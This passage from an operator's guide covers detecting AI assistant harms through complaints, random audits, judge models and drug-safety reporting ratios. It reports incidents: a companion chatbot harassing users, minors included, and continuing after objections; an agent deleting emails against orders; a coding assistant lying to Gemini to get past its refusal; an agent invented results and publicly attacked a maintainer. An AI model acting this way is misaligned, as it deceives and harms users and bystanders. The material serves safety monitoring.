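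The people who write the rules should receive unclear cases, as well as complaints about refusals that the rules required, because the rules may be too strict. Some of the users who complained about content filters in reviews after an update may have been objecting to a deliberate policy change.

A user's reply to a refusal can show its consequences ("I'll just have to guess, then") or add relevant context ("I'm a nurse and he's my patient"). New context may change what the assistant should do next, although users can invent context to get around a rule. The operator should still judge the original refusal by what the user had said at the time.

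Combining the last two steps gives four kinds of refusal. The assistant refused the request in every cell below.

| | The user objects | The user does not object |
|---|---|---|
| **The rules allow the request** | Asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, then writes "It's printed on the box!" This is an over-refusal with a complaint. | A parent asks for the warning signs of child grooming, then leaves. This is an over-refusal and an invisible failure. |
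| **The rules forbid the request** | Asks how to read his wife's messages secretly, then writes "Useless, I have a right to know." This is a correct refusal with a complaint. | Asks for a fake email from a bank, then writes "Fair enough." This is a correct refusal that the user accepts. |

Starting with the complaints would mix the paracetamol case with the husband's and miss the parent's. It could even work less well than choosing refusals at random. Suppose 200 of 1,000 refusals are over-refusals, and users object to 30% of the over-refusals and 40% of the correct refusals, because people with forbidden requests are more persistent. The operator would receive 60 justified complaints and 320 unjustified ones. Only 16% of the complaints would point to an over-refusal, compared with 20% of refusals chosen at random.

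Suppose a judge reads all 1,000 requests, recognises 90% of the allowed ones and wrongly classes 5% of the forbidden ones as allowed. It would find 180 over-refusals and raise 40 false alarms, for a precision of 82%. The operator could then use the complaints to decide which of the 220 to look at first.

A fall in refusals does not always mean the assistant has improved. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, treat refusals as a possible influence on both which model people choose and whether they submit risky prompts at all. If an assistant keeps refusing someone's questions about medication, that person may stop asking them, and the operator's logs would then show fewer over-refusals.

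### Unsafe answers to grateful users

The same procedure works for requests that the assistant answered. The judge decides whether the rules allowed the answer, and only then reads the user's reaction. A message like "it worked, she has no idea" expresses satisfaction, but it also shows that the harm to the wife has begun, which makes the case urgent.

Judging every answer may be too expensive, and the toxicity results suggest that praise alone is a poor guide to which answers to check. Inconsistency is a more promising guide, and an operator can search for it without knowing whether users were pleased. When an assistant refuses a request and then fulfils it after the user sends an empty message, probably either the refusal was an over-refusal or the answer was unsafe. The same is true when it refuses one user and answers another who sent the same prompt, as with the gangster's speech. But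 both replies may be acceptable if the rules leave the decision to the assistant, or if the user added a good reason between the two replies.

This search would miss any unsafe answer that the assistant gives consistently, so the operator should also check a random sample of answers on high-risk topics.

### Sexual harassment in Replika reviews

For some unsafe outputs, the user's objection is essential evidence. A sexual message from a companion chatbot may be welcome to one adult and harassment to another. If the user is a child, the message is unsafe whether or not they object.

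Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, studied complaints about such messages from Replika. They selected reviews as follows:

| Step | Reviews left |
|---|---|
| Collected English reviews from the US Google Play Store, September 2017 to October 2023 | 154,315 |
| Removed very short and very long reviews, then kept those that a classifier labelled negative | 35,105 |
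| Had GPT-3.5 Turbo identify complaints about sexual harassment | 1,040 |
| Read these and removed 240 false alarms | 800 |

Before the third step, two people labelled the same 500 reviews and agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.994). GPT-4 matched their labels slightly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but the team chose the cheaper model, which had a precision of 77%. The team didn't report checking the roughly 34,000 reviews that the model rejected, so some complaints are probably missing. The sentiment filter would also have removed a cheerful review by a child who described sexual messages without objecting to them.

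The researchers then developed a codebook with 13 codes. Two of them coded samples independently and discussed their disagreements until their kappa was at least 0.6 for the codes, after which one person coded the rest. A review could have several codes. These were the most common descriptions of the chatbot's behaviour:

| What users described | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour that continued after they objected | 177 (22.1%) |
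| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for photos | 106 (13.2%) |
| Sexual or romantic messages that led to an offer of a paid subscription | 93 (11.6%) |
| Safety features that didn't work | 85 (10.6%) |
| Sexual behaviour very early in the conversation | 79 (9.9%) |
| Harassment without enough detail to classify | 317 (39.6%) |

Another 23 reviews were about role-play. In some, users said the chatbot continued a sexual scene after they told it they were minors.

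In 21 reviews, users identified themselves as minors. One, an elementary school student, wrote that the chatbot had flirted with them and called the two of them a couple. Another said it had suggested having a child together. These users expressed disgust more often than fear. The team couldn't verify anyone's age, and other minors may not have mentioned theirs, so 21 is not an estimate of how many children received such messages.

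The reviews described problems that ratings could not show. Users wrote that they had repeatedly downvoted sexual messages without effect. From the downvotes, the company could tell that a user disliked a message, but not that downvoting had failed to prevent the next one. Others had typed "stop" or had paid for a setting that made the chatbot a brother or a mentor, and it still made advances. Some had received a blurred sexual image and then an offer to sell them the clear version, which suggests a problem with how the company sold subscriptions as well as with the model.

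The dates of the complaints helped connect them to changes in the app. Complaints increased around September 2022, when Replika's avatars gained the ability to send selfies, and reached 2.97% of the month's reviews shortly before the press began to cover the problem. The paper dates this peak to December 2023, but its data end two months earlier, so the correct date is almost certainly December 2022. Complaints fell after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. This timing is consistent with the new features causing the harassment but doesn't prove it, because the app and its users were also changing in other ways.

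A review can also quote the chatbot accurately but draw a false conclusion from what it wrote. Several users believed that employees were watching them through their cameras, because the chatbot had claimed to be watching. The researchers think the chatbot probably made this up. These reviews are still good evidence of a frightening and unsafe output, but not of spying.

### Public posts about AI agents

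Reviews rarely include the conversation, but people often post screenshots of it on social media. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, used such posts to look for scheming. They define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what the AI's developers or users intend. They also included "scheming-related" behaviour, such as an AI agent openly ignoring an instruction.

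They searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word associated with scheming or with shock, and include an image or a link to a shared conversation. They then narrowed the results:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap model rated as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
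| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging reports of the same event | 698 |

The cheap model had instructions to keep borderline posts, while Claude had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. A score of 5 meant that the post contained clear evidence and that an ordinary error was a less likely explanation. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, and only 30 scored 7 or more.

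In one incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, Google's Gemini refused to help a coding assistant transcribe a video until the assistant falsely said that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments. A satisfaction score might have missed this deception, because the assistant was getting the user what they had asked for.

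Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of possibly relevant posts rose 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that incidents may have risen because agents misbehaved more, more people used them, or users posted better evidence.

#### How far a post proves the event

Each kind of post supports a different conclusion:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
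|---|---|---|
| A description by the user | Someone says that it happened | Whether it happened |
| A screenshot | What the conversation may have looked like | Whether the user edited it, and what came before |
| A link to the shared conversation | What the user and the assistant wrote | Whether anything happened outside the chat, such as a file being deleted |
| A public record of the action, or the operator's logs | What the agent did | Why it did it |

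Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed Claude to mark down jokes, promotions, implausible screenshots and ordinary errors, and they excluded experiments. But a model can't reliably recognise a well-made fake from the image alone, and they accept that some reports may not be authentic. They suggest contacting the person who posted if researchers need more certainty.

They tested Claude on 52 posts that two experts had scored. It agreed with the experts' consensus slightly more closely than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 compared with 0.70, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more). But the team had selected those posts to include examples of each behaviour. In the real search, only about one in 200 of the posts Claude read scored 5 or more, so even a low rate of false alarms could account for many of the 698.

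An AI's confession is weak evidence of its motive, because a sycophantic assistant may agree with an accusation whether or not it is true. In several incidents, the AI admitted to deceiving the user after the user accused it. One coding agent said it had invented results "so you'd stop being angry". The invented results are much stronger evidence that something went wrong.

METR's far shorter list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR scores each case for how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it concealed. The difference between 44 and 698 mostly reflects how the two groups collected and selected cases. Neither number measures how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed or were never posted.

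### When the victim is not the user

The highest-scoring incident on X harmed someone who wasn't using the agent. The agent had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer named Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". Shambaugh had no chat with the agent to rate with a thumbs-down, so he described the incident on his own blog. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not include publishing such a post. The evidence is unusually good because the agent's code submission and blog post were public.

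Some harms draw no complaints. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were using the board to communicate with one another during a task that involved retrieving information from the web. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but outside researchers made the discovery. The people who ran or used the board were affected, but they had no conversation with the agents in which to complain.

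The same problem arises in ordinary chats, as with the girl in the dating-advice case. The wife whose husband wants to read her messages can't object, and if the spying succeeds, she may never learn that an assistant was involved.

Operators need other ways to find these harms. One is a complaint form that doesn't require an account or a copy of the conversation. A victim could submit the harmful output, such as an abusive email, a fake image or a blog post, along with the date. The operator could then search its logs for a match, without telling the victim who the user was. Agents could also attach an identifier to the emails they send and the code they submit, so people know where to complain.

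A complaint form helps only people who know they have been harmed and suspect an AI. To find harm to other people, the operator has to look at what its agents do outside the conversation. It could sample the messages they send, the pages they publish and the accounts they create, and check whether the recipient or website owner had agreed to each one.

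## Checking how much the detector misses

An operator can measure a detector's precision by reading the conversations it flagged. Recall is harder to measure because the missed cases are among the conversations nobody has read, which for most assistants is nearly all of them. An operator that doesn't measure recall can easily conclude from a low number of flags that the assistant is safe, when the detector may be missing harms.

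### One million conversations

Suppose an assistant has a million conversations in a month, and 1,000 of them contain a harm. Users object in 200 of those. The operator's detector looks for objections and catches 140 of the 200, but it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless conversations. A judge model then reads everything the detector flagged and keeps 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms.

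| | Harmful | Harmless | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 140 | 9,990 | 1.4% | 14% |
| Kept by the judge model | 126 | 200 | 39% | 12.6% |

The judge model makes the results usable by cutting the number of conversations people have to read from 10,130 to 326. But it can't raise recall, because it only removes flags. Together, the detector and judge model miss 874 harmful conversations. In 800 of them the user never objected, in 60 the detector missed the objection, and in 14 the judge model wrongly removed the flag. Perfecting both models would therefore raise recall only to 20%.

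An operator with these results could still believe that the detector's recall is 70%. If the operator tests it on 200 conversations in which people have already found an objection, the detector will catch 140. That 70% is correct for objections but is five times the recall for harms.

The operator should also measure the judge model's error rates on conversations that the detector flagged, because these look more like real complaints than ordinary traffic does. If the judge kept 5% of the false alarms instead of 2%, precision would fall from 39% to 20%.

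The judge model could instead read all one million conversations. With the same error rates, it would flag 900 harmful conversations and 19,980 harmless ones, for a precision of about 4%. Its actual recall would probably be below 90%, because most of the harmful conversations would contain no objection to help it identify the fault.

### Failures without an objection

The 20% figure for harms that draw an objection is invented, but it is close to a published one. The study of invisible failures mentioned earlier covered 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and models judged that 62,557 of them contained a failure. Of these, 12% were visible, meaning the user reacted to the problem, 79% were invisible, and 9% were mixed, meaning the user reacted to one problem and missed another. If those labels are right, even a perfect detector of user reactions would have found only about 21% of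 the failed conversations.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, a follow-up to that study, describe the two stages of labelling:

1. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) separately mark each conversation for a long list of signals, such as a factual error, a missed intention or a correction by the user. The models wrote the instructions for this themselves over several rounds, with guidance from the researchers.
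2. Claude Opus 4.6 uses the signals to decide whether there was a failure, whether it was visible, and which of eight types it belongs to if any of it was invisible.

The table lists the types. The last two columns show how much models agreed on each type, measured by kappa, when they saw only the list of signals and when they saw only the conversation.

| Type | What happens | Kappa, signals only | Kappa, conversation only |
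|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The assistant states something false with confidence, and the user accepts it | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Silent mismatch | It gives a plausible answer to a different question | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Drift | It wanders away from the user's goal | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Death spiral | It keeps giving much the same answer despite corrections | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Contradiction unravel | It contradicts itself without acknowledging the change | 0.54 | 0.49 |
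| Walkaway | The user leaves with the problem unsolved and doesn't complain | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Partial recovery | It fixes only part of a mistake | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Mystery failure | The user's goal isn't met, and no other type fits | 0.84 | 0.44 |

#### How reliable the labels are

When models classified failures as visible, invisible, mixed or absent, overall agreement between them (kappa) was 0.84 with the signals alone and 0.62 with the conversation alone. Models given the same list of signals will draw similar conclusions even if the list is wrong, so the lower figure better reflects how clear the failures are in the conversations themselves. With the conversation alone, kappa for the "invisible" label was only 0.46.

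Agreement between models doesn't show that they are right. Models trained on similar data may miss the same errors, and all three could accept the same invented fact. Claude Opus 4.6 also checked a sample of 1,038 failures and judged 95% of them confirmed or plausible. That check has the same weakness, because no person independently established what had gone wrong.

The signals about users were more consistent than those about the assistant. Kappa was 0.70 for whether the user corrected the assistant and 0.81 for positive feedback, but 0.49 for factual errors and 0.20 for silent assumptions. So the count of visible failures is probably more reliable than the count of invisible ones.

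The walkaway type is a particular problem because satisfied users also leave abruptly. Models that read only the conversation agreed on this label 49% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was high when models were given only the signals, but this may mostly reflect one signal, which records whether the user abandoned the thread.

Some of the types also don't fit the word "invisible" well. The definition of a death spiral, for example, includes repeated corrections and growing frustration, which a detector of user reactions should catch.

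#### Conversations with only one exchange

About 59% of the conversations in the original WildChat collection have only one turn, so none of their failures can be visible. Among conversations with several turns, about half of the failures were invisible, compared with 79% overall.

An operator that wants to know how much of its traffic a reaction-based detector can cover should use the figure that includes single exchanges, since harms occur in those too. The figure for longer conversations is a better measure of how often people continue a conversation without objecting to a failure.

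The same point weakens the study's test on newer models. The researchers took 2,000 single-turn prompts from WildChat and replaced the old replies with ones from three models available in 2026. Failure rates fell substantially, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were invisible. But no user saw the new replies, as was also true of OpenAI's similar test on WildChat. The test is therefore evidence that newer models fail less often on such prompts, but it shows almost nothing about how often their users would notice a failure.

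The fall in failure rates is also a reason to be cautious about forecasts made by a model. Claude Opus 4.6 had predicted that 94% of the 1,038 failures in the sample would probably or definitely persist in a much more capable model. These predictions were about the pattern behind each failure, not the overall failure rate, but they still look too pessimistic.

#### Which conclusions survive

Bigspin AI, the company that led the study, has a commercial interest in the result. It describes its product as "detecting conversation failures that standard monitoring misses" in its *llms.txt* (2026), a file that explains the company to AI systems. The code and data are public, so others can check the labels.

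The main conclusion holds even if many of the labels are wrong. If half of the invisible failures weren't failures, and every visible or mixed one was real, about 24,700 invisible failures would remain beside 13,100 others, or 65% of the total. The models would have to be wrong about almost three quarters of the invisible failures for the invisible share to fall below half. The margin is much smaller for conversations with several turns, where the same assumption would reduce the invisible share from about half to a third.

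So an operator can safely assume that users leave many failures unmentioned, and probably most of them when single exchanges are counted, but it should not use the 79% figure in its own calculations. The 63% failure rate and the ranking of failure types are even less reliable, because they depend on what the models classified as a failure. Most of these failures were not harms as a codebook would define them, and nobody has shown that harms go unmentioned at the same rate. Sycophancy probably goes unmentioned more often, since users tend to approve of it.

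#### Who objects

For the follow-up, Potts and Sudhof labelled about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. They added a rating of each user's fluency (skill in working with an AI). The last row below is the first row multiplied by the third.

| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Failures that were invisible | 85.6% | 22.1% |
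| Failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Conversations with a visible failure | 3% | 38% |

Failures were 2.7 times as common among the most fluent users, who also attempted harder tasks, and visible failures were about 13 times as common. An operator that relied on objections would therefore hear mostly from its most skilled users, and might focus on their problems while beginners accepted wrong answers.

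The method partly explains the size of this gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated fluency from the conversation itself, treating passive acceptance as a sign of low fluency and repeated refinement of the answer as a sign of high fluency. People who push back were more likely to be rated fluent, so some link between fluency and visible failures was bound to appear. A fairer test would base the rating on something else, such as how long the person had used the assistant.

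Recall can also vary by topic. The invisible-failures study found that visible failures were unusually common in software development, where the user can run the code and see it break. A detector tested mainly on programming conversations may have much lower recall for medical or legal advice.

### Why searching the logs misses them

An operator that can't rely on users' objections might search its logs for failures directly. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) tests how well this works. In one of its five tasks, a search system is given 40 descriptions of ways an assistant can fail and has to find the conversations that match each one. It searches 507,729 English conversations from 2025, taken from WildChat-4.8M.

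One description is of an assistant that contradicts itself about whether it can generate images. In a matching conversation, the assistant offers to do its best to generate an image and then, when the user asks for a gorilla with a pencil for a torso, replies that it can't create images. In a conversation that doesn't match, the user asks whether the assistant can generate images, and it consistently says no. Both conversations contain words like "generate" and "images", and neither contains a word like "contradiction". The failure shows only when two of the assistant's messages are compared. In other failures in the task, the assistant silently drops an instruction, so the evidence is something missing from the text.

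The table compares four methods. NDCG@10 runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the first ten results are relevant and the most relevant ones come first. The last column is the share of relevant conversations that appeared in the first 100 results.

| Method | NDCG@10 | Found in the first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.006 | 0.5% |
| Search by meaning, with Google's Gemini Embedding 2 | 0.097 | 25.6% |
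| GPT-5.2 running four rounds of searches and reading the results | 0.113 | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2 ranking a pool that includes the right conversations | 0.431 | 83.7% |

For the last method, the researchers had put the relevant conversations into the pool, so it isn't a usable search system. It does show that a capable model can often recognise these failures once it reads them, but the other methods rarely retrieved the conversations that contained them. Tchuindjo and colleagues suggest that repeated searching helped little because such a failure can be spread over many turns and is therefore hard to describe in a search query.

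Training a search model for this kind of query hasn't solved the problem. Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) trained one in *OBLIQ-IR*, and it improved on the best earlier results in the benchmark's other four tasks, which involve tweets, mathematics, writing style and congressional hearings. But on the WildChat task it scored 0.025, well below the 0.113 in the table, and every variant of the training data they tried made the score worse. With only 40 queries, small differences between systems mean little, but no system has come close to the 0.431.

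A better approach is to have a model read each conversation once and describe any fault it finds, then search the descriptions. Tchuindjo and colleagues built the task this way. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, read all the conversations and flagged 14,743 of them, and larger models grouped the faults and wrote the queries. The conversations average about 4,200 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens. At the $0.50 per million tokens assumed earlier, reading them all would cost about $260, plus the cost of writing the descriptions.

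With this approach, recall depends on the model that reads the conversations. The small model flagged 2.9% of its conversations, while the models in the invisible-failures study found a failure in 63% of theirs. The conversations came from different periods, and the small model had the narrower task of finding departures from what the user had asked for. Even so, a twentyfold difference between two collections from the same site shows how much a failure rate depends on the judge and its instructions. The benchmark therefore probably lacks many failures that the small model missed.

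Search is still useful once an operator has found one case of a fault and wants more examples. But a search that finds nothing is not evidence that the fault is rare.

### Auditing the unflagged conversations

To learn how much a detector misses, someone has to read conversations that it didn't flag, chosen at random. The audit has five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of unflagged conversations.
2. Mix in some flagged ones, and don't tell the reviewers which are which.
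3. Have the reviewers read each conversation in full and label it with the harm codebook.
4. Estimate the number of missed harms, with an interval.
5. Repeat the estimate for each main language and user group.

In the first step, the operator should limit how many conversations from one account can enter the sample. Potts and Sudhof found that one source, which appears to be a chatbot in a group for players of the game Blockman Go, produced an estimated 200,000 or more of the conversations in WildChat-4.8M. That source and a popular prompt for generating images together made up 22% of their random sample, and they removed both from most of their analysis. An operator might want to audit such traffic too, but should do so separately.

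#### What 20,000 conversations would show

In the example at the start of this section, 999,674 conversations remain unflagged after both stages, and 874 of them are harmful. A random sample of 20,000 would contain about 17 of these. If the reviewers find exactly 17, the estimates are:

missed harms = 17 ÷ 20,000 × 999,674 ≈ 850

recall = 126 ÷ (126 + 850) ≈ 13%

Chance has a large effect on such a small count. The 95% Poisson interval for a count of 17 runs from about 10 to 27, which corresponds to roughly 500 to 1,360 missed harms and a recall of 8% to 20%. The operator would know that its detector misses most harms, but couldn't tell whether a new version had raised recall from 13% to 16%.

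A smaller audit can be misleading. A sample of 2,000 conversations would contain fewer than two harmful ones on average, and about one time in six it would contain none. When reviewers find none in n conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For 2,000 conversations that is 0.15%, or about 1,500 missed harms in a million. An audit of this size can therefore find no harms even when the detector misses almost all of them.

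#### Reducing the reading

People would need about 670 hours to read 20,000 conversations at two minutes each. A judge model can read them first and flag the ones that look harmful. If it recognises 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the others, people would have about 415 to read, which would take 14 hours. They would confirm about 16 harms, and dividing that count by 0.9 would correct for those the judge model missed.

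The correction depends on the 90% figure, which is hard to check. Reading another 500 conversations that the judge model rejected would probably turn up nothing, whether it had missed two harms or 20. The operator should test the judge model on known harms found without the detector, such as those in support tickets, complaints from third parties or conversations written for the test. Some should be harms that no user objected to, because a judge model that does well on obvious cases with an angry user may do badly on the less obvious ones that the audit is meant to find.

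The operator can also sample more heavily where it expects harm. Suppose 50,000 of the million conversations are about health, and they contain half of the missed harms. A sample of 2,000 health conversations would then contain about 17 harmful ones, the same number as a sample of 20,000 conversations from all topics. To estimate the missed harms for each topic, the operator has to calculate that topic's rate separately and multiply it by the number of unflagged conversations on the topic. Pooling the samples would make harm look far more common than it is. The operator should also keep sampling the other topics, because it may be wrong about where harm occurs.

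#### Languages and user groups

Average recall can hide a group for which the detector misses most failures. If the detector caught 70% of visible failures in every group, then given the visible shares in the fluency study, it would catch about 41% of all failures for the most fluent users and 8% for the least fluent. The operator would get more flags per conversation from the most fluent users and might conclude that the least fluent were better served.

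Separate estimates for each language need large samples. An operator would have to sample 100,000 conversations to find about 17 missed harms in each of five languages at the rate in the example. If that is too many to review, it can combine several months of conversations for the smaller languages, or audit a broader, more common category of fault. A fault that occurs in 1% of unflagged conversations would appear about 20 times in a sample of 2,000.

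The judge model's decisions in each language should also be checked by people who read that language. The invisible-failures study and the WildChat task in *OBLIQ-Bench* used only English conversations, so neither shows how well a judge model works in other languages.

The operator can group users by facts that don't depend on how they write, such as account age, whether they have declared that they are minors, or whether they use the free or paid version. This avoids the circularity in the fluency ratings.

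#### Harms that reviewers can't see

Even careful reviewers will miss some harms. If the user with the Excel macro had never come back, for example, a reviewer would probably have found no harm in the conversation. The audit also can't include deleted chats or those of users who have opted out. It therefore probably underestimates how many harms the detector misses and overestimates the detector's recall.

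Reviewers should note whether the user objected in each missed case. In the example, about 16 of the 17 would contain no objection. Adding more phrases to the detector, or training it on more complaints, would not help it find those 16. The operator would catch more of them with a model that checks the assistant's replies on the topics where the reviewers found the harms.

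## Deciding whether a rise in complaints is real

Complaints go up and down even when an assistant hasn't changed, so an operator has to work out which rises point to a fault. Anthropic has twice needed weeks to do this. It explained the delays in two postmortems, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026). Each traces a wave of complaints to three separate faults.

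The faults made Claude's answers worse, but they weren't sycophancy, over-refusal or unsafe outputs. They are useful because Anthropic published their dates, and complaints about harms are probably at least as hard to tell from noise.

| Fault | Began | Fixed | What users might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to servers set up for very long inputs | August 5, 2025; worse from August 29 | September 4, with the rollout finishing by September 18 | Worse answers |
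| A server setting corrupted some output | August 25 | September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies; obvious errors in code |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both) | September 4 for one model, September 12 for another | The same prompt works once and fails the next time |
| Claude Code, a coding assistant, reasoned less by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | Less intelligent answers |
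| After an hour's break, Claude Code kept deleting its earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices |
| A new instruction told Claude Code to keep its text short | April 16 | April 20 | Worse code |

The first reports arrived in early August 2025, but Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the reports had become more frequent and persistent. In early March 2026, around the time of the first change, Anthropic began looking into reports and had the same difficulty.

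Internal evaluations didn't reveal the faults either time. In 2025, this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still passes the test. In 2026, two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce the bug that deleted reasoning. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found a 3% drop in performance only when it ran broader evaluations during the investigation. Normal evaluation results are therefore not enough reason to dismiss a rise in complaints.

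We can't tell from these two episodes how often such complaints are right, because a company has much more reason to publish a postmortem when the complaints were right than when they were wrong.

### Why the pattern was blurred

A fault that affects few requests barely changes the total number of complaints. Suppose users complain about one in 1,000 normal replies and one in 100 bad ones. An operator handling a million requests a day would normally receive 1,000 complaints. The routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A fault of that size would raise the total to 1,072, which could easily happen on an ordinary busy day. If the fault affected 16% of requests, as the routing error did in its worst hour, the total would be 2,440.

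On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the routing error much worse. Complaints spiked the same day, but the company didn't immediately connect them to the change.

Users' reports also contradicted each other because the 2025 bugs overlapped, had different symptoms, and affected models and platforms at different rates. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server would probably keep getting bad answers, while someone else using the same model had no trouble. About 30% of Claude Code users during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

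In 2026, a bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning caused two kinds of complaint. It made Claude forgetful, and Anthropic believes it also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because the system had to process more text from scratch. An analyst who grouped complaints by symptom would have put the two kinds in separate clusters.

An operator can make such faults easier to find by recording the model, platform, server type, app version and settings with each complaint. In the example with a million requests, the misrouted ones are 0.8% of traffic but produce 80 of the 1,072 complaints, or about 7.5%. That difference is much easier to notice than a 7% rise in total complaints.

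Complaints are particularly helpful when the conversation is attached. Privacy controls limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read, especially when users hadn't submitted them as feedback. The company says it was able to find the 2026 faults because people used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Doctors and patients voluntarily report suspected side effects, and regulators have to decide which reports point to a problem with a drug. One common tool, the proportional reporting ratio, compares the share of one drug's reports that concern a particular side effect with the same share for all other drugs.

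For an assistant, a version can take the place of the drug and a complaint category the place of the side effect. Suppose an operator has these complaints:

| | About flattery | About anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 | 370 | 400 |
| Old version | 40 | 3,960 | 4,000 |

Flattery makes up 7.5% of complaints about the new version and 1% of those about the old one:

ratio = (30 ÷ 400) ÷ (40 ÷ 4,000) = 7.5

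A small count can produce a large ratio by chance, so analysts usually calculate a 95% confidence interval as well. In this example, it runs from about 4.7 to 11.9. With a tenth as many complaints in every cell, the ratio would still be 7.5, but the interval would run from about 1.7 to 32.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual thresholds for a signal. One common rule requires at least three reports and an interval entirely above 1. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) says the choice of threshold matters more than the choice of statistic. It advises reducing false alarms by raising the minimum number of reports, because requiring a higher ratio could hide a side effect that raises the risk only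 modestly.

The European Medicines Agency also advises organisations to test their thresholds on their own data. An operator could apply each threshold to complaints from a past episode whose cause it now knows, and check when it would have triggered an alert.

#### What the ratio cannot show

The ratio doesn't account for how many people used each version. If each version had a million conversations, the new one drew 30 complaints about flattery and the old one 40, so these complaints became slightly less common. The ratio is 7.5 only because other complaints fell from 3,960 to 370, perhaps after the operator fixed a login problem.

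Unrelated complaints can also hide a real rise, as they can with shares of reviews. If an outage had added 2,600 complaints about the new version, the ratio would have fallen to 1. Drug-safety researchers call this masking, and an operator can check for it by recalculating the ratio without the outage complaints.

Finding a good comparison is also usually harder for an assistant than for a drug. Regulators compare a drug with many others, most of which presumably don't cause the side effect. An operator may have only one earlier version to compare with, and if that version was just as sycophantic, the ratio could be close to 1. Comparing with several earlier versions would help.

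The ratio also can't establish what caused the complaints, how common the harm is, or which of two versions is more dangerous. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 100 randomly selected drug studies, many of which made such claims. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* found that the vast majority of published signals from such analyses had not been verified. A high ratio is a reason to read the 30 complaints and the conversations behind them, but a low one doesn't mean the version is safe.

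### Comparing complaints with use

An operator knows how much people use each version of its assistant, whereas drug regulators often don't know how much people use each drug. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses this kind of information by comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who could have reported.

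Suppose one group makes up 10% of users but sends 25% of the complaints about sycophancy, 2.5 times its share of users. Its members may be experiencing more sycophancy, or they may just complain more readily. To distinguish these explanations, Dai and colleagues use the report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events. If 1,000 harmful events lead to 50 reports, the ratio is 5%. Mistaken reports count too, so a group that files many of them has a higher ratio.

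Let R mean that a user reports a harm, Y that the user experiences one, and G that the user belongs to the group. The relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate among all users, Pr(Y | G) ÷ Pr(Y).

1. By Bayes' rule, the group's share of reports divided by its share of users equals Pr(R | G) ÷ Pr(R). A group that sends 2.5 times its share of the reports must report 2.5 times as often as the average user.

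2. Each reporting rate equals a report-to-incidence ratio multiplied by a rate of harm. The over-representation is therefore the group's report-to-incidence ratio divided by the average one, multiplied by the relative risk.

3. Suppose the over-representation is at least β, and the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average. Then:

relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

With β = 2.5 and b = 1.5, the relative risk is at least 1.67, so the group's members experience the harm at least 67% more often than the average user, even if their report-to-incidence ratio is 50% above average.

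The conclusion depends heavily on b, which an operator can't estimate from the reports alone. If the group's report-to-incidence ratio could be 2.5 times the average, the lower bound falls to 1, and the complaints no longer show that the group is at greater risk. An operator can get a rough estimate of b from random audits by comparing the number of complaints with the number of harms that reviewers find, for the group and for everyone.

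For sycophancy, b could be below 1. If a new version's flattery makes its users complain half as often per harmful reply as the average user, an over-representation of 2.5 would mean that the risk is five times the average. Assuming that b is 1.5 would still give a correct lower bound, but it would greatly understate the risk.

#### Using versions as groups

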